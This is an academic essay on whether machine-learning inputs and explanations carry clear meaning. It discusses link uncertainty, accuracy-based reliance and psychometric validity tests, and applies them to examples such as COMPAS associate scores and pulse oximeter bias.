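People who blame complexity for the failure of explanations would deny premise 1 for networks that compute their own features, because the names of the inputs don't describe those features. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) contrasts features that scientists design by hand with features that a network constructs, which may have no clear meaning to anyone in the field.

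For ordinary case files, they would more likely accept the first four steps and deny premise 5. Step 4 concerns faithful explanations, which are hard to get for a large network. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* gives this side some support. If a prediction depends on hundreds of weak features that interact, a short description may not capture it, even if every feature has a clear name.

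Sullivan (2022) would deny premise 5 for another reason. In her view, the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. Defining "missed appointment" exactly would not supply that evidence.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that the justification for believing an algorithm's output can come from outside the algorithm, for instance from evidence that it is reliable. A reliabilist can accept all four steps of the argument but would reject its underlying assumption that people need an informative explanation before they can rely on a decision. On this view, an uninformative explanation does little harm if the outputs deserve trust anyway. This reply is more convincing for a doctor choosing a drug than for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

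Selbst and Barocas would restrict premise 3, since they think that hand-designed credit features mostly escape the problem.

### Vague words in human explanations

A more basic objection to premise 2 is that people explain themselves in vague terms all the time, and others usually understand them well enough. A caseworker might turn someone down as "unreliable", for example, which is vaguer than "three missed appointments". If names needed fixed meanings to inform anyone, hardly any human explanation would succeed.

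The natural reply is that we can ask people what they meant. The caseworker can say that she called the applicant unreliable because he missed three interviews. If he shows her that two of the letters went to his old address, she can take the word back. But the formula has only the number 3. Premise 2 should therefore be weakened to say that a name informs its reader only if its meaning is clear enough for the purpose or someone can clarify it when asked.

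This reply partly favours automated decisions, because the people who build models can be asked too. Selbst and Barocas point out that in a lawsuit the other side can question developers about what they chose and why, and demand their documents. The agency's developers could explain how they defined a missed appointment, but not what happened on a particular Tuesday in March. Only the clerk who made the entry might know that, and she may have forgotten or left.

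Asking people isn't always reliable either. The caseworker might make up a reason afterward. Selbst and Barocas note that their imagined engineer could also invent a plausible link between social media and credit, while knowing it might have little to do with the real one.

The agency could also add a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. But *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* warns that language models can produce fluent rationalisations after the fact, so a confident answer may still be wrong. If the file doesn't record who cancelled the appointment, the chatbot can't determine who did.

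## Two views on which neither is decisive: evidence about the world, and accuracy alone

Even if the agency removed both obstacles by replacing its network with the two-line formula and correcting its files, it wouldn't know whether missing appointments makes people drop out. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that such gaps in the evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, are the main barrier to understanding the world through a model.

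Other writers doubt that the agency needs to know. If its predictions are accurate and it keeps checking them, it may not need a readable formula or inputs with any particular meaning.

### Four models and what people learn from them

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model, which tested whether individual preferences alone could segregate a neighbourhood. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board was segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model shows only how segregation could arise, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Years passed before researchers gathered even limited evidence that such preferences influence where people move.

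She then compares three neural networks she considers equally opaque. The first sorts photographs of moles into healthy ones and melanomas. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them explain why they want to remove a particular mole.

The second, known as Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicted 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It had surprising trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing did not set diabetic patients apart. This suggests that the network relied on doctors' decisions to order tests as well as on signs of disease. The network shows that records can predict illness, but it does not show why people fall ill.

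The third network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly picked which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

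People can learn a lot from the first network about its subject, less from the second and very little from the third. All three are equally opaque, so something else must explain the difference, and Sullivan proposes link uncertainty. Her critics point out that the comparison shows only that evidence about the world matters. To show that opacity doesn't matter, she would need to compare networks that differ in opacity but have equally good evidence behind them.

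### Whether opacity stops mattering

For that second claim, Sullivan relies mainly on an analogy. A climate model may need to compute factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in more than one way, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses. Sullivan thinks the details of a trained network are often unimportant in the same way. Developers know how they trained and tested the network, and tools such as saliency maps give them a rough idea of which parts of the input it uses. She concedes that someone who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would understand little from it.

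Critics reply that factorials are a special case. A short rule gives the factorial of every whole number, so people know what the program computes even if they don't know how. Nobody has such a rule for recognising a handwritten 7. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only tens of thousands of them. Developers can check that a network agrees with those labels, but they learn little from this about what it would do with the rest. Saliency maps don't provide that knowledge, since each describes a single image and some barely depend on what the network has learned.

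The critics also deny that link uncertainty and opacity are independent, because opacity can cause link uncertainty. When researchers don't know which features a network uses, they cannot rule out that it is right for the wrong reasons. For example, the face network's link to prenatal hormones looks weak largely because its developers studied the network and found that it used grooming. If nobody had been able to examine it, the 91% figure might have passed as evidence for the hormone theory.

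How much this weakens Sullivan's argument depends on what counts as understanding. An opaque network can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. If that is enough for understanding, she is right, but if understanding requires a nearly correct explanation of why something happens, opacity makes it harder to achieve.

Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, answers a related criticism from Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. They agree that some details of a model matter no more than the colour of the ink on a map, but they think others are more like the layout of the lines. Sullivan replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what one is trying to understand. Even the programming language matters to someone who wants to know why a system crashes. She therefore asks "which aspects of how the model works need to be known" to reduce link uncertainty in a particular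 case. Her position is weaker than the claim that opacity is no obstacle, and easier to defend. The face network's developers had to find out about the grooming, but they didn't need to know all the network's weights.

### A missing link or a missing mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misdescribed what is missing. She rejects the analogy with toy models like Schelling's and compares machine learning models with phenomenological models, which capture observed regularities but not what produces them. A tide table compiled from a harbour's past records would be a simple example. Such a model is already tied to the world because it comes from observations. People don't know the causes behind the patterns, and Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. She also thinks that Sullivan overstates how far these models provide explanations, even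 how-possibly ones.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine learning models with phenomenological models, and argue that developers can build machine learning models mostly without theory from the field concerned. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, defends the toy-model analogy by arguing that a highly idealized model can be useful even if it does not resemble its subject.

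The agency's formula fits Jensen's description well, since missed appointments may lead to dropping out or night shifts may lead to both. Suppose that 200 people have taken the programme. Of the 100 who missed many appointments, 60 dropped out, and of the 100 who missed few, 20 did. Both accounts fit these figures equally well, but they differ on what reminders would do:

- If missed appointments are the cause and reminders got everyone to attend, the drop-out rate would fall from 40% to 20%.
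- If night shifts are the cause, reminders would leave the rate at 40%.

The agency could collect ten times as many files of the same kind and still not learn which account is true. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is the usual situation when scientists apply machine learning to large numbers of proxies. Many incompatible mechanisms produce almost the same patterns in the data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that scientists have found the right one. The agency would learn much more by sending reminders to a random half of the next intake.

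Jensen's term describes this problem better than Sullivan's, since the pattern in the files is real and only its cause is in doubt. But anyone who uses it here assumes that the pattern is about missed appointments. If clerks also record the agency's own cancellations as absences, the formula is grounded in the clerks' entries, and we would still have to establish how those entries relate to what applicants did.

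### Where unclear inputs belong

One might class unclear inputs as link uncertainty. Tamir and Shech distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty: people may lack evidence that a model is empirically connected to its subject, or the data and the model may represent that subject badly. A count that mixes absences with cancellations seems to be a clear case of the second.

Sullivan's own example of bad representation, however, shows that a link can fail even when the inputs are clear. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, but it existed because of how hospitals already treated those patients, so it was a poor guide to what treatment they needed. Even if "asthma" had meant the same thing in every file, the network would still have misled doctors who used it to plan treatment.

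An input's meaning can also be unclear when the causal link is well established. The agency might establish through careful trials that skipping appointments causes people to drop out, but a 3 in a refused applicant's record could still mean three absences or three cancellations. Even if the agency knew exactly how its clerks had mixed the two, no one could tell from the number what this applicant had done.

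It therefore makes sense to treat unclear input meaning as a separate fault that often causes link uncertainty. The two also need different remedies, since link uncertainty calls for trials and other outside evidence, while unclear inputs call for better definitions and records. Sullivan's argument is about understanding phenomena, and she explicitly sets aside explanations that justify a decision by describing how a model works, which are the kind the applicant receives.

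### Accuracy as the test of a model

The case for relying on accuracy has a long history in statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes two cultures among people who analyse data. The first, which he put at 98% of statisticians, assumes that a fairly simple formula generated the data and draws conclusions from its coefficients. Members of the second treat nature's workings as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman sided with the second group. He argued that when a model fits nature badly, conclusions drawn from its coefficients describe the model rather than nature, and that the most obvious way to check the fit is to compare the model's predictions with what happens.

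One of Breiman's examples is a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Guessing that every patient would survive gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard readable method, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had one of 12.3%. Of the 19 variables, regression ranked variables 7 and 11 highest, but when Breiman ran it on those two alone, its error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than guessing that everyone would survive. The forest ranked variables 12 and 17 highest, and its error rate was 14.3% with either one alone. Breiman concluded that the more accurate model also gave more reliable information about the inputs.

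This is good evidence against using the coefficients of a poorly predicting model to judge which variables are important, but weaker evidence that inputs need no meaning. Breiman refers to the variables in this example by number, which is enough for comparing error rates, but a doctor would have to know what variable 12 is before acting on it. Breiman did not say that meaning was dispensable. He wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", and he doubted that more modelling could make error-ridden data accurate.

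In a reply printed with Breiman's article, the statistician D. R. Cox wanted to start from a question instead of the data, and then ask what exactly the data mean, how people collected them and why some are missing. He accepted that prediction without an explanation may be best for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for changed conditions, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Bradley Efron, another statistician, thought prediction alone "only occasionally sufficient". The post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but the original hepatitis study was also meant to improve understanding of the disease.

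Economists have tried to say more exactly when prediction is enough. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Let π be the payoff, X the decision and Y the outcome, here rain. The effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first part is the direct value of the decision, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella, for example, is worth more if it rains. The second part is the value of changing the outcome. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the second part is zero, and a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. For the agency, choosing whom to admit resembles the umbrella decision, and choosing whether to send reminders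 resembles the rain dance.

Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements. Patients take months to recover, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to 65,395 US Medicare patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. They estimated that reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died soon afterwards, nearly four in five of those affected. Ranking patients this way doesn't require knowing why any of the variables predicts death.

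### What people want interpretability for

Some philosophers generalise this point, arguing that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified trust or freedom from discrimination. If there is another way to achieve that end, they argue, the algorithm's opacity is not the problem. Grote argues similarly in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may prevent models from working on new patients or doctors from making good decisions with them.

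This is persuasive for several of the agency's aims. The agency can compare refusal rates between men and women without explaining any single refusal, and it can test the model on later participants without knowing how the model works. But when an applicant wants to contest an error, the alternative to an explanation is to show her the file. Even if she no longer needs to follow the model, she must be able to understand the entries in the file.

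Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of whether a model does any good. Suppose the agency admitted everyone and used the scores only to decide whom its staff should phone each week. At first staff phone everyone, and 50 of the 100 high scorers and 20 of the 100 low scorers drop out. The prediction that high scorers drop out and low scorers stay is right in 50 + 80 = 130 cases out of 200, or 65%. Staff then stop phoning the high scorers, and 70 of them drop out. The prediction is now right in 150 cases, or 75%, because 20 more people have dropped out. The agency has treated phoning as if, like carrying an umbrella in the earlier example, it had no effect on the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that this kind of harm can occur in a deliberately simple medical setting, and recommends judging models mainly by how they change treatment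 and what happens to patients.

### Fixing meaning by definition

Someone who relies on accuracy could answer worries about unclear inputs by denying that they are unclear. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it, a view known as operationalism. On this view, length is just what one gets by following a certain procedure with a ruler. The psychologist Edwin Boring had said much the same about intelligence in 1923, defining it as what intelligence tests test.

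The agency could likewise define a missed appointment as one that no clerk has marked as attended. The input then has a fixed meaning, since 3 means three such appointments, and it makes no sense to ask whether they were "really" missed. The applicant's complaint that the agency cancelled two of them is about a different concept.

But operationalism is stricter than this defence needs. Bridgman held that two sets of operations, strictly speaking, define two concepts, which should have separate names. By that standard, the comment feature mixes two concepts in one column, since caseworkers differ in when they comment, and starting to count late arrivals as missed would turn "missed appointments" into a new concept. A definition settles what an entry means only where everyone follows the same procedure, and many of the troublesome features cause problems because people follow different ones.

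Bridgman later complained that he had "created a Frankenstein", and admitted that reducing a concept's meaning to operations alone went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists still disagree about how a measure relates to what it measures.

### Predicting poverty from phone records

Mussgnug, in *AI Operationalism*, examines a case where researchers treated a measure as the thing itself. In a 2015 study, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used mobile phone records to predict poverty in Rwanda. Such a method would be valuable because household surveys are expensive and often years out of date. The researchers had call records for nearly all the country's mobile subscribers and used software to turn them into a large set of features. They then phoned about 900 subscribers and asked a few questions about what they owned. They combined the answers into a wealth index, using the weighted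 sum that varies most between households.

A model trained on these 900 people then estimated the index for everyone else. When the researchers averaged its estimates by district and compared them with the large Demographic and Health Survey, the correlation was 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is impressive, but averaging cancels out many individual errors, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes between two neighbours.

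The study describes its result as predicting "poverty". Mussgnug objects that it predicts a stand-in for one survey's wealth index and barely discusses how the index relates to poverty. The main attraction of phone data is that it could provide frequent updates, but the index counts possessions that change slowly, such as a television, a car or a certain type of housing. A family that loses its income this month may still own the television. The index is also hard to compare between countries or over time, and development agencies use it relatively rarely. Mussgnug thinks researchers favour it because it is freely available and because possessions are easier than income or consumption to predict from phone records and satellite images.

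Other critics usually attribute this kind of conflation to naivety. Mussgnug argues that it can also be strategic, because governments want to reduce poverty, and a model that predicts "poverty" sounds useful to them before anyone has shown that it is. Two observations support this. The conflation seems to be most common where the measure is convenient but of doubtful relevance, and rarer where researchers predict established poverty measures. Researchers could also avoid the debate by writing that they predict the wealth index, so ignorance of the details of measuring poverty can't fully explain the conflation.

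The first observation is the better evidence, though it comes from reading examples rather than a systematic count. The second leaves out ordinary shorthand, which people use even when they know better. Mussgnug does not accuse anyone of extensive deliberate planning, so the claim is mainly about the conflation's effects. The conflation also makes criticism harder, because someone who objects that the index misses hunger can be told that "poverty" in this study refers to the index.

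Mussgnug nevertheless sees a limited use for such definitions. The philosopher Uljana Feest has argued that early experimental psychologists used them as temporary tools, to decide what would count as evidence of a poorly understood phenomenon so that research could begin. Researchers in new areas of machine learning might do the same, if they say so and stay ready to revise the definition. Mussgnug thinks this is less helpful for poverty, which people have been discussing since Aristotle.

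### Accurate at predicting what

An accuracy test compares predictions with the recorded target. It doesn't compare them with the construct, and the difference can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the wealth index correlates at 0.6 with the share of people in a district who went hungry last month. The model correlates at 0.916 with the index. Those two numbers don't determine how well the model tracks hunger, but they do set limits:

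- lowest possible: 0.916 × 0.6 − √(1 − 0.916²) × √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.55 − 0.32 = 0.23
- highest possible: 0.55 + 0.32 = 0.87

Even perfect predictions of the index would correlate with hunger at only 0.6, and testing them against the index wouldn't reveal this limit. The same problem arises when a model predicts medical spending as a stand-in for health needs. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* says that spending underestimates the needs of people who can afford less care.

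Some targets have a clear meaning, such as whether a compound contains chlorine. In one of Breiman's consulting projects, a decision tree predicted this correctly 95% of the time. Death is almost as clear, but Kleinberg and colleagues also had to decide when a death makes an operation futile. They counted deaths between one and twelve months after surgery, citing studies in which many patients were still disabled at six months but better at twelve. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain, using signs such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference. These arguments are about what the target means, and the model's accuracy figures would not have helped to make them.

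The view is stronger when applied to the inputs. The Rwandan model could match the survey without anyone interpreting each feature of the phone records. But its accuracy depends on those features keeping the same relation to wealth. If a phone company halved its prices, people might call more without being any richer, and the researchers would need a new survey to notice the error. Similarly, if the agency counted late arrivals, the score of someone who had been late twice would rise by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Regular checks could catch this eventually, but the agency never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have finished the programme.

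Under the agency's target, someone who leaves in the sixth week because she found a job counts as a drop-out. A model could predict this target perfectly and still lead the agency to refuse the applicants most likely to find work quickly.

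## How psychometrics tests whether a number means what its name says

The agency could not learn from any accuracy test that some of its recorded drop-outs had left for jobs. Psychologists have long faced this kind of problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, consists largely of ways to check such scores anyway. An input can clearly fail these checks, but passing them doesn't settle every question about what it means.

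### Whether the number repeats

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not measurement noise. Classical test theory treats each recorded score X as a true score T plus random error E:

X = T + E, and reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Suppose the variance of missed appointments across the agency's applicants is 4, and clerks' random slips account for 1 of it. The reliability is then 3/4, or 0.75. Nobody can see the true score T, but if two measurements share it and have independent errors of equal size, their correlation equals the reliability. Psychologists therefore often give people the same test twice. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) cites correlations between 0.67 and 0.85 for personality questionnaires repeated after several weeks.

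If people supply the scores, researchers can compare two raters. Suppose two caseworkers read the same files and each comments on 40% of them. If each chose those files at random, they would still agree on whether to comment for 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of files, on average. If they actually agree on 72%, they have achieved (72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 42% of the possible improvement over chance. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa.

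A 2003 Pennsylvania study found 72% agreement between interviewers on one item of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used tool for assessing offenders. The state parole board's minimum was 80%, according to *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* (Karp, 2023). The item rates a person's attitude toward convention. Idaho's scoring guide gives a 2 to someone who supports "a relatively pro-social lifestyle" and a 3 to someone "committed and invested in society's institutions", and interviewers could easily disagree about which description fits.

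For a scale made of several questions, researchers also check whether the answers go together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with equal variances and an average correlation of r, it is:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Seven questions with an average correlation of 0.38 give an alpha of 0.81, and fourteen such questions give 0.90. A developer can therefore raise alpha just by adding questions that ask much the same thing.

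None of these figures shows what a score measures. A clerk who always records the agency's own cancellations as absences is perfectly reliable.

### Construct validity

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how psychologists changed the way they judge tests. At first they looked at how well a test predicted something else, such as school grades. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single outcome to check against. They asked whether a whole pattern of evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the attribute.

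If missed appointments measure disengagement from the programme, for example, people who miss many should also do less of the coursework, and reminders should not help them much. If missed appointments mostly reflect lost letters, reminders should help a lot. A failed prediction doesn't show whether the measure or the theory of disengagement is wrong, so researchers need to test several predictions.

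Samuel Messick later brought the different kinds of validity together under construct validity, and in 1995 he distinguished six aspects of it. Each suggests a question about the agency's feature:

| Aspect | Question about missed appointments as a measure of disengagement |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the count cover the main ways of disengaging, such as attending but not taking part? |
| Substantive | Did the applicant's choice produce the entry, or did the clerk's routine? |
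| Structural | Does it make sense to add up absences as if each meant the same? |
| Generalisability | Does a 3 mean the same at another office, in another year or for another group? |
| External | Does the count go with other signs of disengagement, and not with unrelated things? |
| Consequential | What happens to applicants when the agency uses the count, and do faults in the measure harm some of them? |

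The last aspect is controversial because one can argue that harm bears on whether to use a measure, not on what it measures. But on the modern view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. A count of empty appointment slots may be valid for planning how many staff a clinic needs but not for judging whether a patient cares about treatment.

Researchers often examine the external aspect with a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) summarises the design as requiring a measure to correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and to remain distinct from measures of different ones (discriminant validity). Suppose the agency interviews applicants and rates their interest in the programme and the difficulty of their journey. If missed appointments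 correlate at 0.20 with lack of interest and at 0.55 with a difficult journey, "trouble getting to the office" would be a better name for the feature.

Noise limits these correlations. Even two measures of exactly the same thing will, on average, correlate only at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, that is √0.45, or 0.67. (The same noise distorts feature-importance scores.)

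### The same score in different groups

A score can pass all these tests in the population as a whole and still mean different things in different groups. Measurement invariance rules this out. For a score X, a construct C and a group G, it requires:

P(X | C = c, G = g) = P(X | C = c), for every level c and every group g

Among people with the same level of the construct, the distribution of scores must not depend on the group, so their expected scores must be equal across groups. Suppose applicants with disengagement c miss an average of 0.5 + c appointments if they have stayed at one address, but 1.5 + c if they have recently moved, because one letter typically goes astray. The agency's formula multiplies this difference of 1 by 0.5, so applicants who have moved score 0.5 higher on average than equally disengaged applicants who have not. The attribution assigns this 0.5 to missed appointments.

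The problem affects physical measurements as well as social data. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with tests of arterial blood taken within ten minutes. Among fairly reassuring oximeter readings of 92% to 96% at the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood test showed less than 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In intensive-care records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

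These rates don't test the formula directly, because the study compared true oxygen levels among patients with the same reading, whereas the formula compares readings among people with the same true level. If low oxygen had been more common among the Black patients, their rate could have been higher even with an invariant device. Laboratory experiments published in 2005 and 2007 are closer to the formula. Researchers lowered volunteers' oxygen levels by changing the air they breathed, and at low levels oximeters read too high in people with darker skin. Together, the study and the experiments are strong evidence that the readings are not invariant.

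Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues reported in 2022 that errors in pulse oximeter readings had delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic COVID-19 patients qualified for treatment. Recorded race is only a rough proxy for skin pigment, and the size of the error varies between devices. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its earlier guidance accepted as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin.

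The input to a hospital model that uses these readings has a familiar name and a clear unit, but "oxygen saturation: 94%" in an explanation may correspond to different actual oxygen levels in patients with different skin colors.

Researchers could discover this because a blood test provides a better measurement to compare with. Questionnaires usually have no such measurement. Psychologists instead test one question at a time by matching people from different groups who answered the other questions similarly, then checking whether they answer that question differently. This can expose one odd question, but if every question is biased in the same direction, the matching is biased too and the test may miss the problem.

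### Applying the tests to computational systems

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer science. They treat the step from construct to recorded number as a model in its own right, with assumptions that developers should state and test before anyone uses the numbers. Their version of construct validity has seven parts:

- **Face validity:** the measure looks plausible.
- **Content validity:** it covers all the relevant aspects of the construct.
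- **Convergent validity:** it correlates with other measures of the construct.
- **Discriminant validity:** it does not also capture other constructs.
- **Predictive validity:** it predicts relevant observable properties.
- **Hypothesis validity:** it supports what people already know about the construct.
- **Consequential validity:** its use has acceptable effects.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' work. It notes that validity in this framework is a matter of degree and depends on context. The framework therefore yields a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a pass or fail. Researchers also apply construct validity to benchmarks, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and to measures derived from text, for which *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a protocol.

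Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers, nearly all of which built models to infer personality from digital records such as social media posts. Only 20% reported keeping separate data for training, validation and testing. Among those, the credible upper limit for the correlation between the inferred trait and people's questionnaire answers was 0.42 to 0.48, depending on the trait. By comparison, two questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. The few studies that checked suggested that inferred traits were also less stable over time and less distinct from one another. If an employer fed inferred "conscientiousness" into a hiring model, the word "conscientiousness" in an explanation would refer to a noticeably different quantity from the one the questionnaire measures.

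### The priest and the gang member

Greene (2022), in *AI and the Social Sciences*, argues that the meaning of one input, criminal companions, remains unclear even though developers have tested it in some of these ways. Criminologists consider criminal companions an important predictor of reoffending, and several recidivism tools include questions about them.

The JAIS assessment for boys asks "Have your friends been in trouble?" One of its four answers is "Gang member/associate", which gives belonging to a gang and knowing people in one the same code. A version of COMPAS that New York used for adults on probation separates the two, with an option for someone who is not a member but "associates with gang members". Greene imagines an inner-city priest who would have to choose this option. Someone who commits crimes with the gang but has never formally joined would have to choose it too. Karp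 makes the same point about people who do anti-gang work or live in a halfway house.

The standard adult version of COMPAS has seven questions about associates, which appear in Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009). Four ask how many friends or acquaintances fit a description, and three ask about gang membership. Suppose "none", "few", "half" and "most" score 1 to 4, and "no" and "yes" score 1 and 2. This gives totals from 7 to 22, which matches the developer's published range. Two invented people could then answer as follows:

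| Question | Priest | Young gang member |
|---|---|---|
| Friends or acquaintances ever arrested | most (4) | few (2) |
| Who have been in jail or prison | half (3) | few (2) |
| Who are gang members | half (3) | half (3) |
| Who regularly take drugs | few (2) | few (2) |
| Ever a gang member | no (1) | yes (2) |
| Now a gang member | no (1) | yes (2) |
| Interviewer notes suspected or admitted membership | no (1) | yes (2) |
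| **Total** | **15** | **15** |

A score of 15 falls in the second-highest tenth of offenders by the developer's published cut-offs for its combined comparison group, which counts as a high score. Northpointe's document says that a high score may indicate a need to restrict contact with current friends and associates. That restriction might be sensible for the gang member, but it would stop the priest from doing his job.

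### The developer's evidence

The developer reports the kinds of evidence that psychometricians ask for. *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) cites a California study in which retest correlations for the COMPAS scales ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 and averaged 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the LSI-R. The alpha for the associates scale was 0.81 in a sample of 47,679 men. The scale correlated at 0.48 with the LSI-R's companions scale, which the guide counts among "very strong evidence" of construct validity.

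The retest figures are good, but the evidence of convergence is weaker than the guide suggests. With the average reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.64, two scales that measured the same thing would correlate at about √(0.88 × 0.64) = 0.75, though these particular scales may be more or less reliable than average. The guide also lists correlations only between scales with matching subjects. To show discriminant validity, it would need to include correlations between scales with different subjects, such as the associates scale and the LSI-R's scale for alcohol and drugs. If that correlation were also 0.48, both scales might be measuring how troubled a person's life is in general. Some matched pairs barely correlate (0.16 for family and 0.05 for leisure). The guide explains that weakly correlated pairs assess different facets, which is plausible but also shows that scales with similar names may not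 measure the same thing.

Karp also reports that, in the same California study, COMPAS rated 41% of people as having a high level of criminal associates, while the LSI-R rated 16% as high. Only 19% of those whom COMPAS rated high were also high on the LSI-R. These figures imply that about 14% of the people COMPAS did not rate high were high on the LSI-R, so the two groups differed little. The study's explanation for the mismatch was that the LSI-R's scale combines criminal peers with social isolation.

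The comparison also seems to rest on a small group. The guide gives a p-value of 0.08 for a correlation of 0.20, which implies about 75 people if the test was the usual two-sided one. In a group of that size, a correlation of 0.48 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6, and about six people would be rated high on both scales. So the study gives little support for the claim that the scales agree, or for a precise estimate of how badly they disagree.

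Greene's objection would still apply even if all these figures were excellent, because reliability and convergence can't expose a mistake that two measures share. Trained interviewers might agree completely that the priest associates with gang members, and record the same answer a month later. A second questionnaire might also give him a high score, because it asks the same kind of question.

She adds that agreement can hide ambiguity. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty found that giving guidelines to people who label text increased their agreement without improving the labels, because the labelers had to choose options they didn't necessarily believe. Interviewers using one recidivism questionnaire are instructed to record "true" when an offender can't decide between true and false, so the "true" answers range from definite to almost "false".

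### Nomadic concepts

Greene calls a concept Nomadic if it meets two conditions. First, it covers a wide variety of social phenomena, because it has many possible meanings, its boundaries are unclear and it tends to change over time. Second, this variety makes disagreements about the concept hard to resolve by analysis. Being Nomadic is partly a matter of degree. Associating with criminals qualifies, since it can mean planning robberies together or having a cousin with a conviction, and nobody can say exactly how much contact is enough. Occasional meetings with gang members are also more telling where few gang members live nearby. Age at first conviction does not qualify, because conviction and age are both clearly defined.

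Better wording sometimes helps. The JAIS asks boys whether they have ever "tattooed or cut on" themselves, so a yes could reflect either decoration or distress. Asking about self-harm instead would remove much of the confusion. But asking whether friends encourage crime would introduce other Nomadic words. A street artist could truthfully answer yes because his friends admire illegal graffiti. When rewording fails, Greene recommends using variables that are less Nomadic if possible, or placing less confidence in patterns that involve the unclear ones.

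The framework is useful for deciding which inputs to examine first, but it doesn't show how much harm an unclear input does. The priest is a rare exception if nearly everyone with a high associates score is deeply involved in crime. But if a third of high scorers are relatives, neighbours and youth workers, the score is a poor basis for decisions about any of them. Interviewing a random sample of high scorers would help to show which is closer to the truth. Greene's argument shows the limits of the developer's tests more than of testing in general, because researchers could also test her point about neighbourhoods. They could test for invariance by checking whether people with similar involvement in crime get higher scores where more of their neighbours have been arrested.

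### Whether the associates questions affect the risk score

In the LSI-R, they do. Karp describes 54 equally weighted items, and having some criminal acquaintances is one of them.

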